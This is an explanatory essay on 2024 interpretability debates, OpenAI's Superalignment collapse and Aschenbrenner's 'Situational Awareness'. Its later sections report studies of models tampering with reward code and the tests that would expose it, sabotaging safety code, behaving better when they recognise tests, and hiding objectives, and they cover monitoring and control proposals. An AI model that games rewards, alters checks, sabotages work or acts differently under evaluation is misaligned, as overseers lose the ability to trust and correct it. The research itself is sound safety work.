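One commenter replied that the firm was at fault. Anthropic's paper said it was unclear whether its method captured what the researchers cared about, and Chris Olah, who led the team, had told the *New York Times* that many challenges remained. Casper accepted that the team had been open about this, but thought that headline claims such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" contributed to the misunderstanding. Another commenter asked whether steering didn't already count as a practical task. Casper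 answered that a proper test would fix a list of edits in advance and compare how well SAEs and other methods made them.

The best defence of "Scaling Monosemanticity" was that it tested whether SAEs worked on large models, which was an important question. Outsiders could run many of the tests Casper wanted, but not the scaling experiment. This justifies the paper as science, but not the description of its result as progress on safety. The paper itself was more careful about this than some of the publicity.

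### Doubts about the features, and rival methods

Burget (2024), in *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity*, thought the features were reliable only above roughly 30 to 40 percent of full strength, and that few activations were that strong. In the examples shown, the "Rwanda" feature did not respond to the word "Rwanda". Joseph Bloom, another SAE researcher, replied that this could reflect messy representations in the model and not only bad measurement. The grading data don't distinguish between these explanations, though Templeton and colleagues point out that the strongest activations affect behaviour most.

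In July, Bushnaq (2024) questioned in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* how much of a model the features captured. Replacing the activations at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction usually made the model predict text about as badly as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Studying how features interact across layers would require several SAEs at once, which could make the predictions even worse. Neel Nanda, who led DeepMind's interpretability team, agreed but said it was difficult to convert the drop in performance into computing power, and guessed that SAEs could still be useful.

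Four other groups published changes to the method during the quarter, each aimed at a different weakness:

- **Gated SAEs**, from Google DeepMind in April, addressed shrinkage. One part of the encoder decides which features are active and pays the sparsity penalty, and another sets their strengths without paying it. In models of up to 7 billion parameters, they needed about half as many active features for a similar reconstruction.

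- **Transcoders**, by Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and Nanda, addressed a gap in what SAEs can explain. An SAE shows which features are present at one point, but not how a layer computed them. A transcoder learns to imitate the layer itself, predicting its output from its input through a sparse set of features. It matched SAEs on sparsity, accuracy and interpretability in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, and let the researchers trace how earlier features produced later ones.

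- **End-to-end SAEs**, from Apollo Research in May, addressed wasted features. An ordinary SAE gets credit for reconstructing parts of an activation that have no effect on the output. Apollo trained SAEs to preserve the model's output probabilities instead. On GPT-2 small, these preserved more of the model's performance with fewer features, at no measured cost to interpretability.

- **Top-*k* SAEs**, from OpenAI in June, addressed shrinkage and dead features together. They keep the *k* strongest features, set the rest to zero and need no penalty. In the three-concept example, an SAE with *k* = 1 would have no reason to lower the strength from 1 to 0.9. OpenAI trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4, and only 7 percent were dead. Even so, putting its reconstruction into GPT-4 cost as much performance as cutting the training compute by about 90 percent.

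The OpenAI result is the most direct improvement on Anthropic's largest run, although the two SAEs were trained on different models. It also supports Bushnaq's point, since an SAE with far fewer dead features still lost much of what GPT-4 could do.

### What happened to SAEs after 2024

In January 2025, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues at Stanford released AxBench, a benchmark that compared SAEs with the kind of baselines Casper had demanded. It tested how well each method steered models and detected concepts in them. Prompting was best at steering, a simple difference of averages was among the best at detecting concepts, and SAEs were not competitive at either.

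DeepMind's team reported its own negative results in March. It tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including jailbreaks unlike those in the training data. A linear probe, a simple classifier fitted directly to the activations, did this almost perfectly. Classifiers that used a few SAE features did worse, especially on the unfamiliar jailbreaks, and training the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap. Templeton and colleagues had listed the lack of chat data in their own SAEs' training as a superficial limitation. DeepMind's result suggests that this limitation mattered a good deal, but that fixing it wasn't enough. The team then made SAE research a lower priority.

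The Manifold prediction market *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* was to resolve to "yes" if researchers achieved at least eight of the ten on a model about as good as Claude 3 Sonnet by 26 May 2025. It resolved to "no".

SAEs have done better as a way to form hypotheses. In March 2025, Anthropic trained a model with the hidden objective of exploiting known flaws in the systems that score AI answers, and challenged four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, and SAEs were among their tools. They also had the training data, which made the task much easier, so the exercise doesn't show that SAEs were necessary. In September, Anthropic used SAE features to study how training had changed Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found stronger representations of fake or suspicious content. When the researchers suppressed representations linked to recognising a test, the model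 misbehaved somewhat more often, so its good behaviour in tests had depended partly on recognising them. An SAE's unsorted list of features has an advantage in this kind of problem because a probe requires someone to specify the concept first.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that DeepMind's team was moving away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" towards solving particular safety problems and measuring progress on them. That is close to what Casper had asked Anthropic to do. Soon afterwards, in a December 2025 talk called *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cited the Sonnet 4.5 work as an influence.

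Anthropic kept using SAEs and still called them "a valuable tool" in its June *Circuits Updates* (2026). A newer method replaces the SAE's list of features with a description in plain language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases where Claude believed it was in a test but didn't say so. AI agents with access to these descriptions also beat the baselines on a benchmark where they investigate a deliberately misaligned model, the sort of comparison that was missing in 2024. The descriptions can still be wrong, however, because training rewards accurate reconstruction and not truthful text.

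Nick Cammarata, who had worked on some of the original evidence for superposition, raised a more basic challenge in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which argues that researchers misread that evidence and that most neurons in modern models are understandable without an SAE. A preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B counted the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately and found one main job for roughly 90 percent of them. The figure depends on what counts as one job, and Cammarata presents the argument as a working hypothesis. The argument also concerns neurons, while Anthropic's 2024 SAEs decomposed the residual stream, where a single coordinate has no particular meaning. If the argument holds up, researchers could study the neurons that write to the stream and would have less need to decompose the stream itself.

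In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's team had shifted over the past year from trying to fully explain neural networks to work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. SAEs had been the main tool of the old agenda, which was to break models into interpretable components and describe how they interact. One reason for the change is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output catches less. According to Lindsey, fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic now runs monitors based on these translations on its deployed models, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

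## May and June 2024: Superalignment is dissolved and "Situational Awareness" appears

Interpretability was also one part of OpenAI's plan for aligning AI smarter than people. OpenAI announced the plan in *Introducing Superalignment* on 5 July 2023 and gave itself four years to solve the problem. Developers align chat models largely by having people rate their answers, which stops working once the answers are too hard for people to judge. So OpenAI's new Superalignment team would build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run it on vast amounts of computing power, and use it to align stronger systems step by step. The team would use AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems, and would automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of it inside the model. It would also train some models to be misaligned on purpose, to check that its methods caught them.

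Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. OpenAI promised them 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by that date, spread over four years. The amount was fixed, so its share of the total would shrink as OpenAI bought more chips.

### The resignations and the missing compute

Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May 2024, the day after OpenAI presented GPT-4o, and Leike followed within hours. *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, the LessWrong post that tracked the news, at first called the reasons unclear, "as usual when safety people leave OpenAI". On 17 May, Leike said he was leaving because he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities, his team had sometimes struggled to get compute, and safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The same day, news broke that OpenAI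 had dissolved the team. The company reassigned the roughly 25 remaining members, and John Schulman, another co-founder, took over alignment research.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work, who said the team never received anything close to 20 percent. OpenAI's leaders gave it far less in the quarterly budgets and routinely rejected its requests for extra capacity. One source said that nobody had explained how to calculate the figure. It could have meant 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the total in the fourth. If it meant the second schedule, OpenAI hadn't yet broken its promise in May 2024, but it is hard to see how the company meant to keep it after dissolving the team.

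OpenAI didn't comment to Kahn. Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, had already replied to Leike on 18 May. They thanked him but didn't address the compute, and they described an approach based more on rigorous testing of the models under development than on theoretical work about future ones.

LessWrong readers disagreed about the Superalignment team's purpose. One called it safety-washing and welcomed the resignations because they ended the pretence. Another thought that OpenAI had competing factions, and that Altman's side had agreed to the team, or tolerated it, because the safety side wanted it. This reader argued that a company interested only in appearances would have spent the money on marketing and lobbying, since the typical policymaker had probably never heard of Superalignment. The first reader replied that the difference hardly matters if one faction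 can drive out the other. A documented safety effort could also help OpenAI keep control of its research if the government ever tried to nationalise or ban it.

Sutskever voted to fire Altman in November 2023 and never came back to work after Altman's return. Five of Kahn's sources said the trouble with compute grew worse from then on, which fits the faction account. Another said the team had had the problem from the beginning, which fits safety-washing better. The faction account seems more likely overall, because the team did publish real research and lost influence when its most powerful supporter did. But the two accounts have much the same implication for anyone deciding whether to rely on OpenAI's public promises.

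### The exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

On 17 May, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit agreement banned former employees for life from criticising the company or acknowledging that the ban existed. This was why people who left so rarely explained themselves. Anyone who refused to sign or later broke the agreement risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April after losing trust in OpenAI's leaders, had refused to sign and expected to lose his equity.

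Altman conceded on 18 May that the provision on cancelling equity should never have been in any document. He said that he hadn't known about it, that OpenAI had never used it, and that former employees could contact him to have their agreements fixed. The LessWrong poster objected that what mattered was whether OpenAI had threatened to take people's equity. This is right, since a threat can silence people even if no one carries it out. On 22 May, Piper published company documents with Altman's signature that gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' equity. This made his claim of ignorance harder to believe, although executives do sign documents they haven't read closely. The next day OpenAI began releasing former employees from the ban on criticism.

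On 4 June, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, and six stayed anonymous. Kokotajlo signed it, as did Neel Nanda, who had supervised the refusal research. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because these protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the dangers of AI weren't illegal. They asked companies to:

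- drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks;
- set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body;
- let staff discuss risks openly, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not retaliate against staff who make confidential information about risks public after other channels have failed.

The last request was the most contentious because it would let employees decide for themselves when the other channels had failed. California's SB 53 has since put part of the list into law. It protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities and requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, but it does not create a right to go to the press.

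### The argument of "Situational Awareness"

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on the Superalignment team until OpenAI fired him in April 2024. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he said he had asked outside experts for feedback on a safety document and OpenAI treated this as a leak. He published his 165-page essay series on the same day as the open letter. He also launched an investment fund focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the knowledge work people do, so he stood to gain if investors came to share his view.

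In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) estimated that the compute used to train leading models was growing about threefold a year and that better algorithms were adding about as much again, so "effective compute" was growing about tenfold a year. He expected it to reach about 100,000 times GPT-4's level by the end of 2027. That increase would roughly match the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he compared to the gap between a preschooler and a smart high-school student. He also expected gains from "unhobbling", which meant giving models tools, time to think before they answer, and the ability to work independently as agents.

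He concluded that models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Companies could then run 100 million or more of them, which might make a decade of algorithmic progress, another 100,000-fold gain, in one year. Superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than any human, would follow by the end of the decade.

Aschenbrenner expects the US government to take charge of superintelligence because it would be a decisive weapon. In the chapter *IV. The Project* he predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the leading labs will more or less voluntarily merge into a national effort and their core researchers will move to a secure site. His precedent is Covid, when the government dismissed the threat for weeks and then spent trillions of dollars. He thinks that start-ups can't keep Chinese spies out and that no chief executive should command such a weapon alone. He says he is mainly predicting the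 government project, not recommending it, but he also calls it the only sane option.

### His case that alignment is solvable

The chapter *IIIc. Superalignment* largely defends the plan of Aschenbrenner's old team. He agrees that human ratings will fail. If an AI writes a million lines of code in a language it has invented, no rater can tell whether the code contains a security flaw. But he expects the first systems able to automate AI research to be only somewhat smarter than people, and thinks several methods could align them. Checking work is often easier than doing it; for example, he can judge in hours a paper that took months to write. An AI assistant can point a human checker to the suspicious line of code. And a model trained to be honest on questions that people can check may stay honest on questions that they can't.

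The Superalignment team had tested a version of that last idea in December 2023. To simulate people supervising something smarter than themselves, it trained GPT-4 on labels produced by a small model about as capable as GPT-2. GPT-4 did better than the small model, but worse than it would have done with correct labels.

Aschenbrenner also hoped for lie detectors that read a model's activations, and for models that keep reasoning in plain English. He was less hopeful about fully reverse-engineering a model. He wrote that sparse autoencoders would help but wouldn't be enough, because many features might look like "truth" and nobody could tell which one tracked what the model believes. DeepMind and Anthropic later shifted towards more modest goals, which suggests he judged this well.

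Once people could trust these somewhat superhuman systems, millions of copies would work out how to align the next generation. In case that failed, he wanted the systems kept off the internet, monitored by other models and without knowledge of biology and chemistry. He also wanted developers to avoid, for as long as possible, training models by trial and error on long tasks, because this could reinforce lying and seeking power, which often work. He called this approach "muddling through" and admitted that, given the stakes, it was "in some sense a terrible plan".

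### The replies

Rob Bensinger of MIRI, which had just begun campaigning for a worldwide halt, replied on 6 June. He agreed that superintelligence was probably 5 to 15 years away and that the companies weren't taking the danger seriously, but he didn't think anyone could align a superintelligence in that time. He argued that an AI weak enough to be safe but strong enough to solve alignment may not exist, and that even if it does, people would need to check its honesty and its answers within weeks or months.

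This is the most serious objection, because it follows from Aschenbrenner's own premises. The faster automated research goes, the less time people have to check it. He raised the same worry, and his answer depended on extremely competent management by institutions he described as unprepared. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner*, also judged him dangerously overoptimistic about alignment.

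There is now some evidence on both sides. In "Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures" (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026), AI agents worked on ten measurable failures in small open models, such as deception and flattery. They reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. But in "TASTE" (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026), the best model agreed with experts about which of two safety proposals was better only 60 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Automated alignment research has therefore worked where progress is easy to measure, but Bensinger's problem of checking the rest remains open.

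Joe Rogero, who had also just joined MIRI, condensed the first two chapters in *Situational Awareness Summarized* and added his own questions. Aschenbrenner had partly answered the worry that companies would run out of training data by citing insiders' optimism, but Rogero pointed out that a chief executive would be unlikely to tell investors anything else. He also suspected that Aschenbrenner had counted some gains twice, since some of those credited to better algorithms might come from unhobbling. Both points weaken the case for AGI by 2027. But Rogero also asked why Aschenbrenner expected automated researchers to speed up progress only tenfold, so he didn't think the errors all made progress look too fast.

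Other critics objected that the essay would feed the race with China that it predicted, because officials in Washington who believed a race was inevitable would prepare for one, and Beijing would respond. Bensinger thought that China's government had so far shown little interest in AGI, and wanted the United States to lead an international ban. Aschenbrenner considered a treaty fanciful because either side could break out of it and win. His claim to be only describing events is a poor defence, since he was also urging the government to act. In November 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build AGI, although there is no proof that it got the idea from him.

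Much of this dispute depends on how likely a catastrophe is if someone builds superintelligence soon. If the chance is 5 percent, a ban that might collapse halfway looks riskier than racing, but if it is 90 percent, almost any attempt at a ban is better.

### Two experiments from June

Two results posted on 17 June bear on parts of the argument. Ryan Greenblatt's "Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o" concerned unhobbling. ARC-AGI is a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet designed to resist memorisation. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids related by a hidden rule, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid. Language models did badly, and GPT-4o on its own solved fewer than 10 percent.

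Greenblatt had GPT-4o write about 8,000 short programs for each puzzle, using prompts with worked examples of careful reasoning. He ran the programs on the example pairs, showed the model the mistakes in promising ones so it could revise them, and chose answers from the programs that reproduced the examples. This method solved 50 percent of the puzzles he tested from the public evaluation set, compared with 34 percent for the previous best method. It solved 72 percent of an easier set, on which people score 85 percent. The organisers of a prize for the benchmark later measured 43 percent on puzzles they hadn't published.

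The gain came without any retraining, which supports Aschenbrenner's view that models had abilities nobody was yet using. However, the method needs a quick way to reject thousands of wrong answers, such as checking them against the example pairs, and most research questions have no such check. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, reached 87.5 percent in December 2024 using a very large amount of computing power, and the organisers have since introduced harder versions of the test.

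"Sycophancy to Subterfuge", by Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic, tested whether small kinds of cheating lead to serious ones. They trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded cheating, from agreeing with a user's politics to editing a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. Then they gave it a task it had never trained on, in which it could edit the code that computed its reward. It did so in 45 of 32,768 attempts, and in 7 of those it also altered the tests that would have exposed the change. A model trained only to be helpful never edited the reward code in 100,000 attempts. Training the model to stop flattering users made the tampering rarer but didn't eliminate it.

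The rate is only about 0.14 percent, and the researchers designed the tasks to encourage cheating. The result still matters for Aschenbrenner's plan because dishonesty spread from easy cases to hard ones, and the plan relies on honesty spreading in the same way.

Later work gave more realistic evidence for the worry. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents about ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks from the company's own training. When the model learned to cheat on the tests, it also became more deceptive in general and tried to sabotage safety research code 12 percent of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely stopped the cheating from spreading to these other behaviors. "Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs" (Højmark and colleagues, July 2026) studied versions of o3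 from a training run without safety training. It found that later versions more strongly favored what their grader would reward when that conflicted with what users or developers wanted.

### How the forecasts compare with 2026

Aschenbrenner was most accurate about investment. In *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* he forecast about $500 billion of global AI investment in 2026. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone planned up to about $740 billion of capital spending that year, based on figures in Fortune (October 2026), "Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...". Some of that isn't for AI, but his estimate was probably too low.

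His forecast for the largest computing clusters was also good at first. He expected them to need about 100 megawatts in 2024 and 1,000 in 2026, which implies about 316 in 2025. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the largest in March 2025 needed 300. But by about 2030, Aschenbrenner forecast a cluster needing 100 gigawatts and costing more than $1 trillion, while *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects 9 gigawatts and $200 billion. He also expected the industry to ship the equivalent of tens of millions of Nvidia H100 chips in 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the world's stock at about 20 million in May, so shipments for the year are probably near the bottom of that range.

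AGI by 2027 is still possible. METR's "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure" (November 2026) reports that public models complete half of its tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. Another year at that rate would bring it to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. But these are largely software tasks with answers that METR can check, and a researcher also has to decide which questions are worth asking. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher that sets its own questions by March 2028, only slightly later than Aschenbrenner's date.

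Aschenbrenner's political forecasts have been the least accurate. He expected Washington to be close to starting a national AGI project by late 2026. Leicht argued in *Three Notes on 'Situational Awareness'* that such a decisive response was unlikely, and so far Leicht has been right. The leading labs are still private competitors. The Pentagon has designated one of them, Anthropic, a supply-chain risk, after Anthropic sought assurances that the military wouldn't use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026), "Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld". None of this resembles the voluntary merger Aschenbrenner predicted, though his forecast runs to 2028. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, also finds the essay more convincing on computing and energy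 than on politics, and notes that the government has loosened export controls where Aschenbrenner expected tighter security.

### OpenAI's safety teams after Superalignment

Leike joined Anthropic on 28 May 2024 to lead similar work, and Schulman followed in August. Sutskever founded a company called Safe Superintelligence in June. OpenAI created a board committee on safety and security but kept closing teams. It disbanded its AGI Readiness group in October 2024 and its small Mission Alignment team, which was less than two years old, in February 2026. OpenAI still does its own alignment research and has given $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund that the UK's AI Security Institute created for independent research.

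The strongest evidence that safety staff still have influence at OpenAI came in September 2026, when the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters (September 2026), "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports". The tests had reportedly found more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI gave up a planned release, so the decision is hard to dismiss as safety-washing. It also fits the approach Altman and Brockman described in 2024, which was to test each model and act on the results. But such tests work only while people can recognise bad behaviour, and OpenAI had set up Superalignment for the time when they no longer can.
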